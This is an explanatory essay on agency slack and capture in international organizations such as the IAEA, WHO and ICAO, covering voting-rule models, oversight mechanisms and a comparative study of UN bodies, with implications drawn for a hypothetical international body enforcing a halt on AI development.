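# Agency slack and capture in international organizations with technical mandates, and what they imply for a body overseeing an AI halt

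## How states delegate technical work to international organizations

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty to do work they would otherwise do separately or bargain over case by case. Some have a technical mandate, meaning that their members expect specialists to supply inspections, standards or medical advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes common rules for international flights. Each has governing bodies in which member states vote and a secretariat, the permanent staff under a director general or secretary general.

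Critics of international organizations tend to make one of two complaints, which seem to contradict each other. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) begins with the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization (WTO). A central theme of those protests was that the WTO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had become runaway bureaucracies, in which professional economists pursued their own programme. Other critics say powerful countries use the same institutions to exploit poor ones. Some also describe an organization that served its founders well for some years, until another political actor took it over.

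All of these complaints are about delegation gone wrong. States handed over authority for a purpose, and the critics think it now serves the purposes of either the staff or a powerful outsider. Both complaints can be true of one organization at once, since most members may have little influence over a secretariat that one member can easily influence. Hawkins and colleagues take a milder view. They treat international organizations as bureaucracies that their political masters control to varying degrees, much as governments control their own ministries, and they argue that good delegation is not inherently harder to design between states than within one.

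### Principals, agents and slack

The terms used here to sort out these complaints come from principal-agent theory, which economists and scholars of domestic politics developed first. Hawkins and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent that allows the agent to act on the principal's behalf. The grant is limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to take it back.

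A principal must both grant an agent authority and be able to withdraw it, so the power to dismiss someone does not by itself make a principal. The United States Congress can impeach a president, but it is not the president's principal in that respect because it did not give the president the office. It becomes one when it authorizes the president to design, say, environmental regulations and keeps the power to withdraw that authority. In an international organization, the agent is usually the secretariat, and the principal is usually the member states acting together. These states form a collective principal because they must agree under a voting rule before they can instruct or correct the agent. A single member is therefore not the secretariat's principal, however large it is and however much it pays.

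Agency slack is independent action by an agent that the principal does not want, and it has two main forms. Shirking is doing less work than the principal wants, as when an inspectorate avoids difficult sites. Slippage is moving policy from the principal's preferred outcome towards the agent's own. An inspectorate commits slippage if it quietly applies a stricter limit than its members agreed because its scientists think the agreed one too lax, even if the scientists are right. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the theory fits altruistic agents as well as greedy ones. This matters for technical bodies, where staff may depart from instructions out of professional conviction.

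Two further terms, discretion and autonomy, describe how much freedom the agent has, and people often use them as synonyms. Discretion is freedom that the principal grants on purpose, by setting a goal and leaving the means open. A commander who orders a lieutenant to take a hill and leaves the tactics to him grants much more discretion than one who orders a frontal assault at noon. Autonomy is the range of independent action left to the agent once all the principal's controls (screening candidates, monitoring their work and punishing failures) are in place. It is partly unintended, because no control is perfect.

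Hawkins and colleagues use the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to show how much discretion and autonomy can differ. The inspectors had wide discretion because they could largely decide for themselves which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, far less than their terms of reference suggested, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them to produce particular results.

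In Hawkins and colleagues' account, an agent can use its autonomy to help the principal as well as to undermine it. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Büthe's review of the book in which the chapter appeared, restates autonomy more narrowly as the range of actions an agent could take against the principal's interests. The broader version suits inspection better, because states that set up an inspectorate need it to be able to report things that some of them would prefer not to hear, which it could not do without some autonomy.

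States also cannot eliminate agency losses. Hawkins and colleagues define these to include both the damage from slack and the resources the principal spends on contracts, monitoring and control, so supervising even a perfectly loyal secretariat involves some loss. States therefore have to weigh the losses they expect against the benefit of having the work done.

### How capture differs from slack

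Capture is the steady bending of an organization's decisions towards one state or industry and away from its mandate. It differs from slack in that the preferences of that state or industry prevail rather than the agent's own, and the secretariat may be entirely obedient to it. Influence alone is not capture, since members of any organization bargain and large members usually get more of what they want. A single lost vote is therefore very weak evidence of capture. The term applies when the tilt persists across decisions and makes the organization worse at its stated job.

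Hawkins and colleagues describe two ways in which a third party, someone who neither grants nor can revoke the agent's authority, may influence what the agent does. It can persuade the principals to change their instructions, or it can bypass them and work on the agent directly. Their examples are domestic, such as campaign donors and interest groups, but an airline lobby or a powerful government could use the same two routes. If a government wins over enough of a board's members, by argument or by threats, the secretariat receives a valid instruction and carries it out, so there is no slack in the strict sense. If the same government privately pressures the staff into doing something that the members as a group did not ask for, the result is both capture and slack. The Iraq inspections are close to the line between these cases, because the pressure came from particular members of the Security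 Council, while the authority to give instructions belonged to the Council as a whole.

The distinction between slack and capture matters in practice because their remedies conflict. Members who fear slack will want short terms of office, tight budgets and frequent reporting. Each of these also gives a state that wants to influence the organization a way to do so, and the strongest states have the diplomats and money to use it.

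### Three organizations

States opened the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for signature in October 1956, and it came into force in 1957. It gives the Agency two tasks that are in some tension. The Agency promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy, and it applies safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures meant to ensure that nuclear material under its supervision is not used for military purposes. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. A simple majority decides most questions, but finance, amendments and the suspension of a member need two-thirds. A Board of Governors, now made up of 35 states, holds day-to-day authority. The outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects another 22, taking geography into account. The Board also decides most matters by simple majority,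 with two-thirds needed for the budget. It appoints the Director General for four years, subject to the Conference's approval, and the Director General works under its control. The Statute requires the permanent staff to be kept to a minimum. The Agency now has roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year.

A single article gives the Agency's inspectors discretion and also lets states control them. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. But the Agency must consult the state concerned before it designates inspectors, and that state may send officials with them, provided they do not delay the work. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The inspectors establish the facts, but the Board, which is made up of governments, decides whether a violation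 has occurred. If it finds one, it reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

**WHO.** The WHO Constitution dates from 1946 and came into force on 7 April 1948. WHO's task, far broader than the IAEA's, is to direct and coordinate international health work so that all peoples reach the highest possible level of health. The World Health Assembly, in which every member has one vote, meets each year and sets policy. It needs a two-thirds majority for important questions, such as adopting a treaty or amending the Constitution, and a simple majority for the rest. An Executive Board of 34 people with technical qualifications in health prepares the Assembly's work. The Assembly elects 34 states, and each chooses one member of the Board. The Board nominates the Director-General, and the Assembly appoints the nominee for a five-year term, which it can renew once.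 The Assembly can also adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. WHO is by far the largest of the three organizations. Its members approved a budget of US$4.2 billion for the two years 2026 and 2027, and it had about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025, before deep cuts.

The main technical task of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is to set standards for matters such as airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and accident investigation. Fifty-two states signed its founding treaty, the Convention on International Civil Aviation (Chicago Convention), on 7 December 1944, and the organization came into being on 4 April 1947; it now has 193 members, according to ICAO. The original text, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948), provided for a yearly Assembly with one vote per state and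 a Council of 21 states. Later amendments enlarged the Council, which now has 36 seats, and the Assembly now meets at least once every three years, according to ICAO. The Council runs the organization between Assemblies. The Assembly must give adequate representation on the Council to the states of chief importance in air transport, to those that provide most of the facilities for air navigation, and to the major regions of the world. The Council acts by a majority of its members, appoints the Secretary General and sets the Secretary General's conditions of service.

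The ICAO Council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard then takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval. This gives the 36 governments on the Council considerable power over the other 157, but under the United Nations Treaty Series text, a state that finds a standard impracticable can notify ICAO that its own practice differs. The drafters also guarded against industry influence by barring states' representatives on the Council from taking an active part in operating an international air service or having a financial interest in one.

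ICAO has the smallest regular budget of the three. Its *Financial Statements and Reports of the External Auditor* (2026) record an original appropriation of CAD 122.8 million for 2025. Total revenue that year was CAD 340.7 million, because ICAO also earns fees and runs projects that states pay for separately. Assessed contributions, the membership payments that every state owes on an agreed scale, made up 38 per cent of that revenue. Salaries, benefits and project personnel accounted for CAD 200.7 million, or 59 per cent of spending. A working paper by ICAO (2025) shows that the Council asked the Assembly for CAD 376.6 million for 2026 to 2028. The version that the Assembly approved, ICAO's *Budget of the Organization* (2025), allocates CAD 281.0 million to the six strategic goals over the three years, about 60 per cent of it for safety and security.

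The three founding treaties contain nearly the same rule: the head and staff may not seek or accept instructions from outside the organization, and members undertake not to try to influence them. In the IAEA Statute, this rule appears in the same article that places the Director General under the Board's control. Together, the two provisions mean that states may direct the secretariat jointly, through a vote, but not individually. Slack occurs when the secretariat ignores those joint instructions, and a state attempts capture when it gives the secretariat private ones. The rule is weakly enforced. The IAEA can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute, but only if the Board recommends it and two-thirds of the Conference agrees, and most of the states best placed to exert pressure have designated seats on that Board.

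### What an AI halt would ask of such a body

An AI halt is an enforced international stop on developing AI systems above an agreed level, which states could define by the systems' capabilities or by the computing power used to build them. No such agreement exists. If states made one, they would need an organization to verify and administer it, and this halt body would be especially exposed to both agency slack and capture. Its staff would depend on the halt for their jobs and budget, and they would hold much of the evidence on whether it was still necessary. They could prolong it or extend it to research that the members never meant to stop, and they might do so because they sincerely believed the risk was greater than governments admit. The body could also be captured and let a favoured party break the halt. The International Civil Aviation Organization can tolerate a state that gives notice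 of a departure from one of its standards, since most flights remain safe and everyone can see the exception. A single secret exemption would make a halt much less effective, because the exempted state or company could go on developing AI while its rivals had stopped. Parties would therefore have a strong reason to seek an exemption, and those with the most to gain would probably be the ones that already lead in AI, whose cooperation the halt body would need most.

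## How voting rules and oversight set an agency's freedom

Member states can correct a secretariat only by acting together, so its freedom depends on how many of them must agree under the voting rule. Political scientists describe this with a simple spatial model, which places policies and preferences at points along a line. Its main result is that the secretariat's policy stands as long as no coalition large enough to overrule it prefers another.

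The model came out of research on the United States Congress. Richard McKelvey, William Riker and others had shown that majority voting can cycle, with every policy losing to some other policy. Pollack (1995), in *Obedient Servant or Runaway Eurocracy?*, traces the approach to Kenneth Shepsle's 1979 argument that congressional committees and procedures prevent this cycling by limiting which alternatives come to a vote. Other scholars of American politics, including Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, then asked how far agencies and courts could depart from what legislators wanted. *Delegation, agency, and agenda setting in the European Community* (1997), the published version of Pollack's paper, asked the same question about the European Commission, which proposes and carries out European law, and about the European Court of Justice and the European Parliament.

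### Nine members and one secretariat

Suppose an agency has nine member states, and its secretariat decides how strictly to apply a limit, on a scale from 1 (lax) to 9 (strict). The first member prefers level 1, the second level 2, and so on, and each prefers levels closer to its own. The secretariat chooses first. The members can then replace its choice with any other level if enough of them vote to do so.

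If five votes are enough, only level 5 is safe. At level 6, members 1 to 5 would all prefer a slightly laxer level, and they have the votes to get it. At level 4, members 5 to 9 have the votes to get a slightly stricter one. If the rule requires six votes, level 6 becomes safe, because only five members want to go lower and only three want to go higher. The safe range is then 4 to 6. It widens to 3 to 7 with seven votes and to 1 to 9 with unanimity, since any change within that range would leave at least one member worse off. In general, if *n* members are numbered from laxest to strictest and *k* of them (more than half) must agree to overrule the secretariat, the safe range runs from the preferred level of member *n* + 1 − *k* to that of member *k*.

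A secretariat whose preference lies inside this range can get exactly what it wants. One that is stricter than every member will choose the strict end of the range, so in this example each extra vote the rule requires moves the outcome up one level.

Vetoes have a similar effect. Suppose that nothing can change unless the members at 2 and 8 both consent. The member at 2 would refuse to make any policy between those levels stricter, and the member at 8 would refuse to make it laxer, so the secretariat could keep any policy from 2 to 8. It would have just as much freedom if eight of the nine members had to agree to a change. A third veto for the member at 5 would add nothing, because the members at 2 and 8 already block every change that it would block. The secretariat's freedom depends on how far apart the veto holders are. McCubbins (1999), in *Abdication or Delegation?*, draws a similar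 lesson from American government, where the House, the Senate and usually the president must agree to a new law. An agency may be able to keep its policy there by pleasing just one of them. The states that lead in AI would probably ask for vetoes in a halt body, and if they disagreed about how strict the halt should be, their vetoes would make it hard to correct the secretariat.

Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, apply the same model to seven governments, numbered from 1 (least favourable to European integration) to 7 (most favourable). Unanimity protects every outcome from 1 to 7, a rule of five in seven protects 3 to 5, and a simple majority protects only 4. The five-in-seven rule approximates the European Union's "qualified majority", a weighted vote that then required 62 of 87 votes. If the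 Commission and the Court want more integration than any government, they will choose the upper end of whichever range applies.

These results rest on strong assumptions. Tsebelis and Garrett suppose that governments can easily see what their agents do and easily vote to change it, that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and that the agents dislike having their decisions overturned. When watching and voting are hard, the agent has more freedom than the model implies. The simple-majority result also requires that members disagree about only one issue. If they are arguing about who pays for inspections as well as how strict they should be, there may be no central policy that beats all others, and majority votes may again cycle from one policy to another without settling.

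Governments can reduce an agency's freedom by writing narrow instructions in advance, although Tsebelis and Garrett reply that governments must agree on those too, which is harder under unanimity than under majority rule. An agency is also less free if governments might disobey it. Tsebelis and Garrett cite work by Bernadette Kilroy, who found that the European Court tended not to rule against the declared views of certain coalitions of member states, even where the formal rules protected the Court. Under any voting rule, a halt body would have the same worry about a state strong enough to ignore it.

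### When the secretariat needs approval first

In the example so far, the secretariat can act unless enough members vote to stop it, so a high voting threshold gives it more freedom. If it instead needs members' votes before it can act, a high threshold restricts it. The safe range then protects the existing policy, and the result is deadlock.

Suppose the same nine members have a current level of 3 and the secretariat wants 7. The secretariat can make one proposal, which the members can only accept or reject. If it needs seven votes, it must win over member 3, who already has its preferred level and refuses any change. If it needs six, it must win over member 4, who will accept any stricter level below 5, because that is closer to 4 than the current level is. If it needs five, it must win over member 5, who will accept any stricter level below 7.

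| Votes required | Range in which the secretariat is safe from an override | Result if it acts first | Result if it needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only | 5 | just under 7 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 | just under 5 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 7 | 3 (no change) |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | 7 | 3 (no change) |

With a threshold of seven, the secretariat therefore gets everything it wants under one procedure and nothing under the other. In the first row, it does better by asking permission than by acting alone because the members cannot amend its proposal. If they could, they would settle on level 5.

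Pollack (1999), in *Delegation, Agency and Agenda Setting in the Treaty of Amsterdam*, uses the term formal agenda setting for the power to make proposals that members can adopt more easily than they can amend. The European Commission had considerable agenda-setting power of this kind where a qualified majority of governments could adopt its proposal but only a unanimous vote could change it. Where adoption also required unanimity, any government could veto the proposal, so the Commission had little or no such power.

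In Tsebelis and Garrett's account, the history of the European Union fits this pattern. Until 1987 governments could in practice veto new laws. The Commission would have been very hard to overrule in applying those laws, but governments passed so few that it had little to apply. The Court was better placed because it could interpret the founding treaty, which already existed and which only a unanimous vote could amend. From 1987 governments used qualified-majority voting much more. They passed more laws, which gave the Commission more to propose and carry out, but they could also correct it more easily. This account interprets a few broad periods in which much else changed, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it.

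Some organizations use both procedures for a single decision. At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Council approves a standard by a two-thirds vote, and a majority of all members can then override it by registering their disapproval. A new standard therefore needs 24 of the Council's 36 votes, and a government outside the Council that wants to stop it must get 96 others to object too.

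For a halt body, the choice between the two procedures could matter more than the number of votes required. Suppose inspectors suspect a data centre of breaking the halt. If seven of nine members must approve an inspection, any three can block it. If the inspection goes ahead unless seven members vote to stop it, any three can ensure it happens. The first rule protects states from harassment by the inspectors, but it also lets a suspected member block an inspection with the help of two allies, which the second rule prevents. The same choice arises in deciding whether a halt ends unless members renew it or continues until they vote to end it.

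### Screening, reporting and sanctions

States can constrain a secretariat before it makes a decision they dislike. According to McCubbins, an agent can impose a loss on its principal only if the agent can act without prior consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check afterwards. A control can work by removing any one of these conditions.

Screening, which means choosing an agent for its competence and likely loyalty, reduces the conflict of interest. It happens before the work starts, so it helps little if the staff's views change later, and it gives influence to whoever does the choosing. Procedures can limit what the agent may do without consent by defining the tasks it may take on, the legal instruments it may use and the steps it must follow. A second agency can also hold part of the authority. McCubbins cites American workplace safety,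 where the original design required one institute to identify a hazard before a separate agency could regulate it. A halt body could similarly have one office measure what a company has built and another decide whether that breaks the rules.

Reporting requirements make it easier for principals to check the agent afterwards. McCubbins discusses the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires American agencies to give notice before they make a rule, invite comments, address the evidence they receive and publish their members' final votes. The notice period prevents an agency from presenting politicians with a finished policy and an organized group of supporters. It also lets politicians learn who would object to the rule, and how strongly, before the agency adopts it.

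The other controls are of little use without sanctions. The sanctions Pollack lists include cutting the budget, refusing appointments, passing new legislation to override a decision and rewriting the agency's mandate. Each requires a decision by the principals, so the voting problem applies here too. An agent can drift far from what most members want without the required majority voting to sanction it, and it can go further if its principals disagree. Pollack calls treaty revision the "nuclear option" because it is highly effective but requires every government's agreement and domestic ratification. He expects governments to use it rarely, and only against flagrant disobedience that all of them oppose.

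These details matter in the European Union's oversight committees, where officials from the member governments review how the Commission carries out the law. Advisory committees can only give an opinion. A management committee can send a Commission decision to the governments' own Council if a qualified majority of the committee disapproves of it, while a regulatory committee sends it there unless a qualified majority approves. Tsebelis and Garrett report that the Council needed a qualified majority to overturn the Commission in either case, even though the regulatory procedure sounds much stricter. They also report that about 80 per cent of European legislation between 1987 and 1995 did not use these committees.

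### Police patrols and fire alarms

Members can use these sanctions only if they learn that something has gone wrong. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of finding out. In police-patrol oversight, the principal routinely inspects what the agent does, for example by auditing it or checking a sample of its decisions. In fire-alarm oversight, the principal makes it easy for people affected by the agent's decisions to complain, and waits for them to do so.

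McCubbins thinks politicians have good reasons to prefer alarms. They spend less time searching, they know that somebody cares about the problems they hear of, and they can claim credit for fixing them. A patrol may spend a lot of effort on matters no voter cares about. Alarms also help legislators supervise experts who know more than they do, since a legislator who hears from several interested parties can often judge whether an agency is serving his or her interests without mastering the technical details. On this view, a legislature that holds few inquiries may still control its agencies well.

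But an alarm only helps control an agency if someone responds to it. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Bellodi uses 13 million public comments on proposed American regulations to study which complaints get Congress to act, and finds that its members respond selectively. Overseers can therefore control an agency closely where the complainants have political weight and very little elsewhere.

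Alarms would work unevenly for a halt body too, because complaints are a reasonable protection against inspectors who are too strict but a poor one against those who are too lenient. A company whose harmless research the inspectors had stopped would complain to its government. A favoured company that the inspectors quietly allowed to continue would say nothing, and its rivals might never find out. Members would therefore need patrols to catch leniency, such as a second team that repeats a random sample of inspections, including those in which the first team found nothing wrong.

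Patrols cost money, though, and each member would rather another paid. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models this problem with two principals and one agent. Only the agent knows how much of a project's cost is unavoidable. Either principal can pay for an audit, which reveals this amount with some probability, and both principals see the result.

An example with invented numbers shows how principals can end up auditing too little. Suppose that each of two principals would gain 10 from learning the truth, and that an audit costs 3 and succeeds half the time. The first audit is worth 5 to each principal, so one of them will pay for it. A second audit would raise the chance of success from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth another 2.5 to each. That is a joint gain of 5 for a cost of 3, but a principal who paid for it alone would lose 0.5, so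 neither will.

In Gailmard's model, the two principals audit too little even though they both value the project. He also finds that better auditing can make the shortfall worse. If a single audit succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a second adds only 16 percentage points, so each principal has even more reason to leave the job to the other. Principals may still audit when they get a private benefit from it, such as publicity, and at some audit costs the model produces the right amount of oversight. In an organization with many members, however, the few that pay for checks are likely to be those with the most money or the strongest interest in the result. A shared audit office that every member has to fund would reduce this problem.

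### Arguments against tight control

Controlling an agency takes resources, and Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl argued in 2020 that it also weakens the competence members want from the agency. *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues, 2024) sets out their argument. A competent agent is hard to control because its principals depend on work that it could withhold. Tight control also makes an agent less competent, because staff who expect their principals to impose their own answers have little reason to build up expertise and learn to wait for instructions.

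Rittberger and colleagues accept this tension between competence and control but argue that principals have more options than picking a point between the two. They separate control over people, such as the rules for appointing and removing an agency's leaders, from control over processes, such as who sets its priorities and work programme. Principals can loosen one and keep the other tight. The European Medicines Agency, for example, is largely free to set its own processes and priorities, but principals control its staff fairly tightly. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre has the opposite arrangement, yet the two agencies have equal overall formal independence. The researchers examined the formal rules of all the European Union's agencies and found that legislators vary the mix with the agency's task. They did not measure how the agencies behave, so their study does not show whether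 these arrangements preserve competence.

Foreign aid offers some evidence on performance, because headquarters there also struggle to supervise distant staff. In *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, Honig (2018) used case studies and project data from nine aid organizations, including the World Bank, the European Commission and Britain's Department for International Development. He found that parliaments and executive boards constrained some of these organizations more than others, and that this affected how tightly managers controlled their field staff. Tight control harmed performance, particularly in unpredictable settings, and the politicians' efforts to improve results sometimes made them worse overall.

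Honig argues that rules meant to stop field workers from exploiting their freedom can also stop them from responding to what they find. This probably applies to inspectors visiting AI companies, whose equipment and methods could change faster than any checklist could be updated. But aid workers usually deal with people who want the project to succeed, whereas an inspector may be dealing with a company that wants to hide something. Discretion could help inspectors as much as it helps aid workers, but leaving a bad inspector unsupervised could also do as much harm. Honig's result is a good reason to let inspectors choose where to look and what to ask, but a much weaker reason to let their conclusions go unchecked later.

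Giandomenico Majone and Karen Alter make the more basic objection that some of the bodies states create are not meant to be agents at all. Majone considers a government that wants others to believe its promise to enforce a strict rule on its own companies. Even if the government is sincere, others can see that it will be tempted to relent when enforcement becomes expensive or an election approaches. Its promise is more believable if it hands the decision to someone it cannot instruct or easily dismiss. Majone describes this relationship as fiduciary, like that of a trustee who looks after property for somebody else. Pollack makes the related point that a truly independent regulator has little reason to be lenient with any particular state's firms.

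Alter applied the idea to international courts in 2008. In her account, states choose trustees for their professional standing and expect them to use their own judgement. Governments that dislike a ruling therefore have to rely more on persuasion and on challenges to the court's legitimacy than on threats to rewrite its mandate. The wide safe range that unanimity creates is useful for a trustee because it makes the promise believable.

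Tsebelis and Garrett are sceptical of one version of this view, in which the European Court escapes political retaliation by insisting that it only applies the law. Governments would have to miss what academics find obvious, even though governments have more reason than academics to watch the Court. Tsebelis and Garrett think that governments usually understood what they were delegating, and that the Court was reluctant to push into areas close to the core of national sovereignty because it feared governments would cut back its powers. If they are right, a trustee's independence lasts only while its principals find it useful.

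An AI halt would contain a promise of this kind, because each party would stop only if it believed that the others' companies had stopped too. That favours giving no government, or majority of governments, control over the inspectors' findings of fact. The case is weaker for decisions about where to set the limit, which members may have good reason to revise as they learn more about the technology. Even for findings of fact, the trustee argument assumes that the trustee stays impartial. If one state gained private influence over the inspectors, the other members would already have given up most of their means of correcting them.

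## When secretariats act against their members' wishes

Voting rules and oversight determine how far a secretariat could depart from its members' wishes, but not how often it does so. Slack is hard to observe because members seldom know everything the staff did, and a secretariat that looks disobedient may only be using the discretion they gave it. Most researchers have therefore studied one or two organizations in detail. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) compared sixteen UN institutions, including the IAEA, ICAO and the WHO, to find which organizational features are associated with slack.

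### Sixteen institutions compared

Their evidence comes from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that reviews the management of 28 UN entities. Heldt and colleagues took every organization on which the Unit had published a standardized report, and coded 23 such reports. They counted the World Tourism Organization twice, before and after a major reorganization, which gave them seventeen cases. They scored each case on four features that they expected to make slack easier:

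- High delegation means that the director general leaves many decisions to departments and field offices. The head can then blame them when something goes wrong.
- Staffing rules favour the secretariat when it controls recruitment and promotion. They favour the members when governments vet candidates or pay for temporary posts through earmarked contributions, which donors tie to a chosen purpose.
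- Wide outside access means that charities, companies or other organizations take part in the work. Staff can use these outsiders' information against the members, and outsiders can draw staff towards their own aims.
- A vague mandate sets goals without defining functions, so the staff have more room to interpret it.

Heldt and colleagues inferred slack from four things that dissatisfied members might do: hire someone to evaluate the organization, set up a committee to monitor it, cut its budget or cut its staff. An organization scored 0 if its members had done none of these, 0.3 for one, 0.7 for two and 1 for three or more.

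Seventeen cases are too few for ordinary statistics to show how four features combine, so the researchers used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that regularly accompany an outcome. It treats each feature as a set, such as "organizations whose staffing rules favour the secretariat", and gives each case a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs. A case is more in than out if it scores above 0.5. A case's score for a combination of two features is the lower of its two individual scores, so the WHO, with 1 for staffing rules and 0.7 for outside access, scores 0.7.

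Four features, each present or absent, give sixteen possible combinations, and the seventeen cases fell into ten of them. The researchers kept the five combinations most reliably associated with slack, then dropped any feature that made no difference. For instance, organizations with favourable staffing rules and wide outside access showed slack whether delegation was high or low and whether the mandate was vague or precise, so the researchers left delegation and mandate out of that explanation.

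Two paths to slack remained. One combines staffing rules that favour the secretariat with wide outside access, and the other combines such staffing rules with high delegation and a vague mandate. Two figures describe how well the paths fit:

- Consistency measures how far the cases on a path also show slack. For each case, one takes the lower of its path score and its slack score, adds these up and divides by the total of the path scores. The result is 7.8 / 8.1, or 0.96.
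- Coverage measures how much of the slack the paths account for. It divides the same 7.8 by the total of the slack scores, which is 10.7, and comes to 0.73.

The two paths account for nine of the eleven cases with slack. Most of the pattern comes from staffing. Ten of the eleven cases in which staffing rules favoured the secretariat showed slack, compared with one of the other six. The World Tourism Organization comes closest to a before-and-after test. After its reorganization, its staffing score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 and its slack score fell from 1 to 0.3, although internal delegation rose and the other two features stayed the same. But one case cannot establish a cause, and the organization's members may have had less reason to punish it after it reformed.

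Two organizations were exceptions to the staffing pattern. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, donors had considerable control over staff through earmarked funds, but Heldt and colleagues still found slack. The Office's members never completed the 1997 merger that created it, and it still had two governing commissions with separate budgets. Earmarking gave control to only some members, so the members as a group may still have had little. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) showed little slack even though its managers controlled hiring. Its mandate was precise, its authority was centralized and it gave outsiders little access. It also relied on temporary workers, issuing 6,477 short-term contracts in the year to June 2001, almost twice the number of its regular staff. Heldt and colleagues suggest that this high turnover kept many workers from absorbing the secretariat's own norms.

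Of the IAEA, ICAO and the WHO, only the WHO counts as a case of slack:

| | IAEA | ICAO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delegation | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Staffing rules favour the secretariat | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Wide outside access | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Vague mandate | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Agency slack | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The IAEA's Director General and senior managers closely controlled its internal procedures, with weekly meetings at several levels, and a budget cut was the only sign of slack. At ICAO, governments on the Council took part in daily management and in appointing professional staff, which left the secretariat little room to act alone.

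Surprisingly, the coders scored the WHO's very broad mandate as precise and ICAO's mainly technical one as vague. Reversing those two scores would not change either organization's classification, because the WHO is on the path that doesn't depend on the mandate and ICAO's staffing score keeps it off both paths. But the scores are a reason for caution about the path that depends on a vague mandate, which is based on only three organizations.

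### Punishment as evidence of slack

A larger difficulty is that members may punish an organization that has done nothing wrong. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their examples illustrates it. In 2011 the UN's educational and cultural organization, UNESCO, admitted Palestine as a full member, with support from its secretariat, Russia and African and Arab states. The United States saw this as slippage, withheld its contribution and later left. But governments had made the decision, and the secretariat answered to the members as a group, not to the United States alone. UNESCO's budget was cut heavily whether or not its staff had defied that group. Some scholars doubt that staff are generally the main problem. Ranjit Lall, for example, argues that member states are a greater danger to an organization's performance.

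The measure can also miss slack, and this error is harder to detect. If members never learn about the slack, or cannot agree on a response, the organization scores zero. Divided members under a demanding voting rule would find it hardest to agree on a new committee or a budget cut. The spatial model predicts the most slack under these same conditions, so the measure is likely to miss it there. The IAEA's low score shows that its members rarely reacted in these ways, which is weaker evidence that the secretariat obeyed them than it first appears.

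The Joint Inspection Unit's reports are also the source for both the organizations' features and the signs of slack. An inspector with a poor opinion of an organization might criticize its hiring and describe its members' complaints at length, which would make the two seem more closely connected than they are. Where a report did not discuss delegation, the coders assumed delegation was high, because the Unit often complains that there is too little. To reduce such errors, Heldt and colleagues had two people code each report independently and compared the results with other studies.

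Even real slack can have good results. Heldt and colleagues cite the European Central Bank, which stretched its mandate during the euro crisis, and some scholars cite the WHO's conduct in the 2003 SARS outbreak as another example. A score of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the members were better or worse off.

### The WHO in the 1990s

The WHO's score of 0.7 reflects an outside evaluator and a monitoring committee. The coders recorded no cuts, although members had frozen its regular budget and reduced its staff in earlier years. This may be because the standardized reports begin in 1999. Heldt (2017) describes this earlier history in *Regaining control of errant agents* and asks why members found it so hard to regain control.

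In the 1980s the WHO's secretariat backed health programmes that counted social development as a reason for funding, which developing countries wanted. The United States, a major donor, thought this went beyond the organization's mandate, and critics complained of irresponsible budget growth and bad management. Heldt treats the episode as slack, but that is debatable because developing countries were members with equal votes, and the secretariat may have been closer to the majority than its critics were. Later complaints fit the definition of slack better because they concerned whether the WHO was doing its job. In 1993 the Joint Inspection Unit reported shortcomings in the WHO's work to improve local health systems, and in 2001 it judged the organization's effect on its members' health systems "very limited".

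Members first tried closer monitoring. The secretariat agreed to carry out only about a third of the Unit's recommendations, so members relied on an internal oversight office, an external auditor and, from 2009, a committee of independent experts. The internal office had one full-time evaluator, and its chief auditor reported to the Director-General, who ran the organization the office was supposed to audit. The United States Government Accountability Office objected to this in 2007, but the WHO replied that changing it would deprive the Director-General of an internal audit service.

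The WHO's structure made monitoring even harder. It had six regional offices and 154 country offices. The governments of each region chose their own regional director, whom the full membership could not easily threaten to dismiss. In the 1990s headquarters knew little about how the regional and country offices spent their money. When the African office refused to give the external auditor information, she resigned, saying she could no longer guarantee that the audit would work.

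Members could also impose sanctions, but these lost much of their force. The WHO's permanent staff fell from 4,693 in 1991 to 3,846 in 1998, a cut of 18 per cent, and then grew to 6,233 by the middle of the 2010s. Heldt attributes the recovery to new sources of money. In 2014 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation gave the WHO US$256 million, compared with US$300 million from the United States. Governments could also move their health spending elsewhere, as the United States did when it turned to the World Bank in the 1980s. This put pressure on the WHO but did not make its regional offices easier to supervise.

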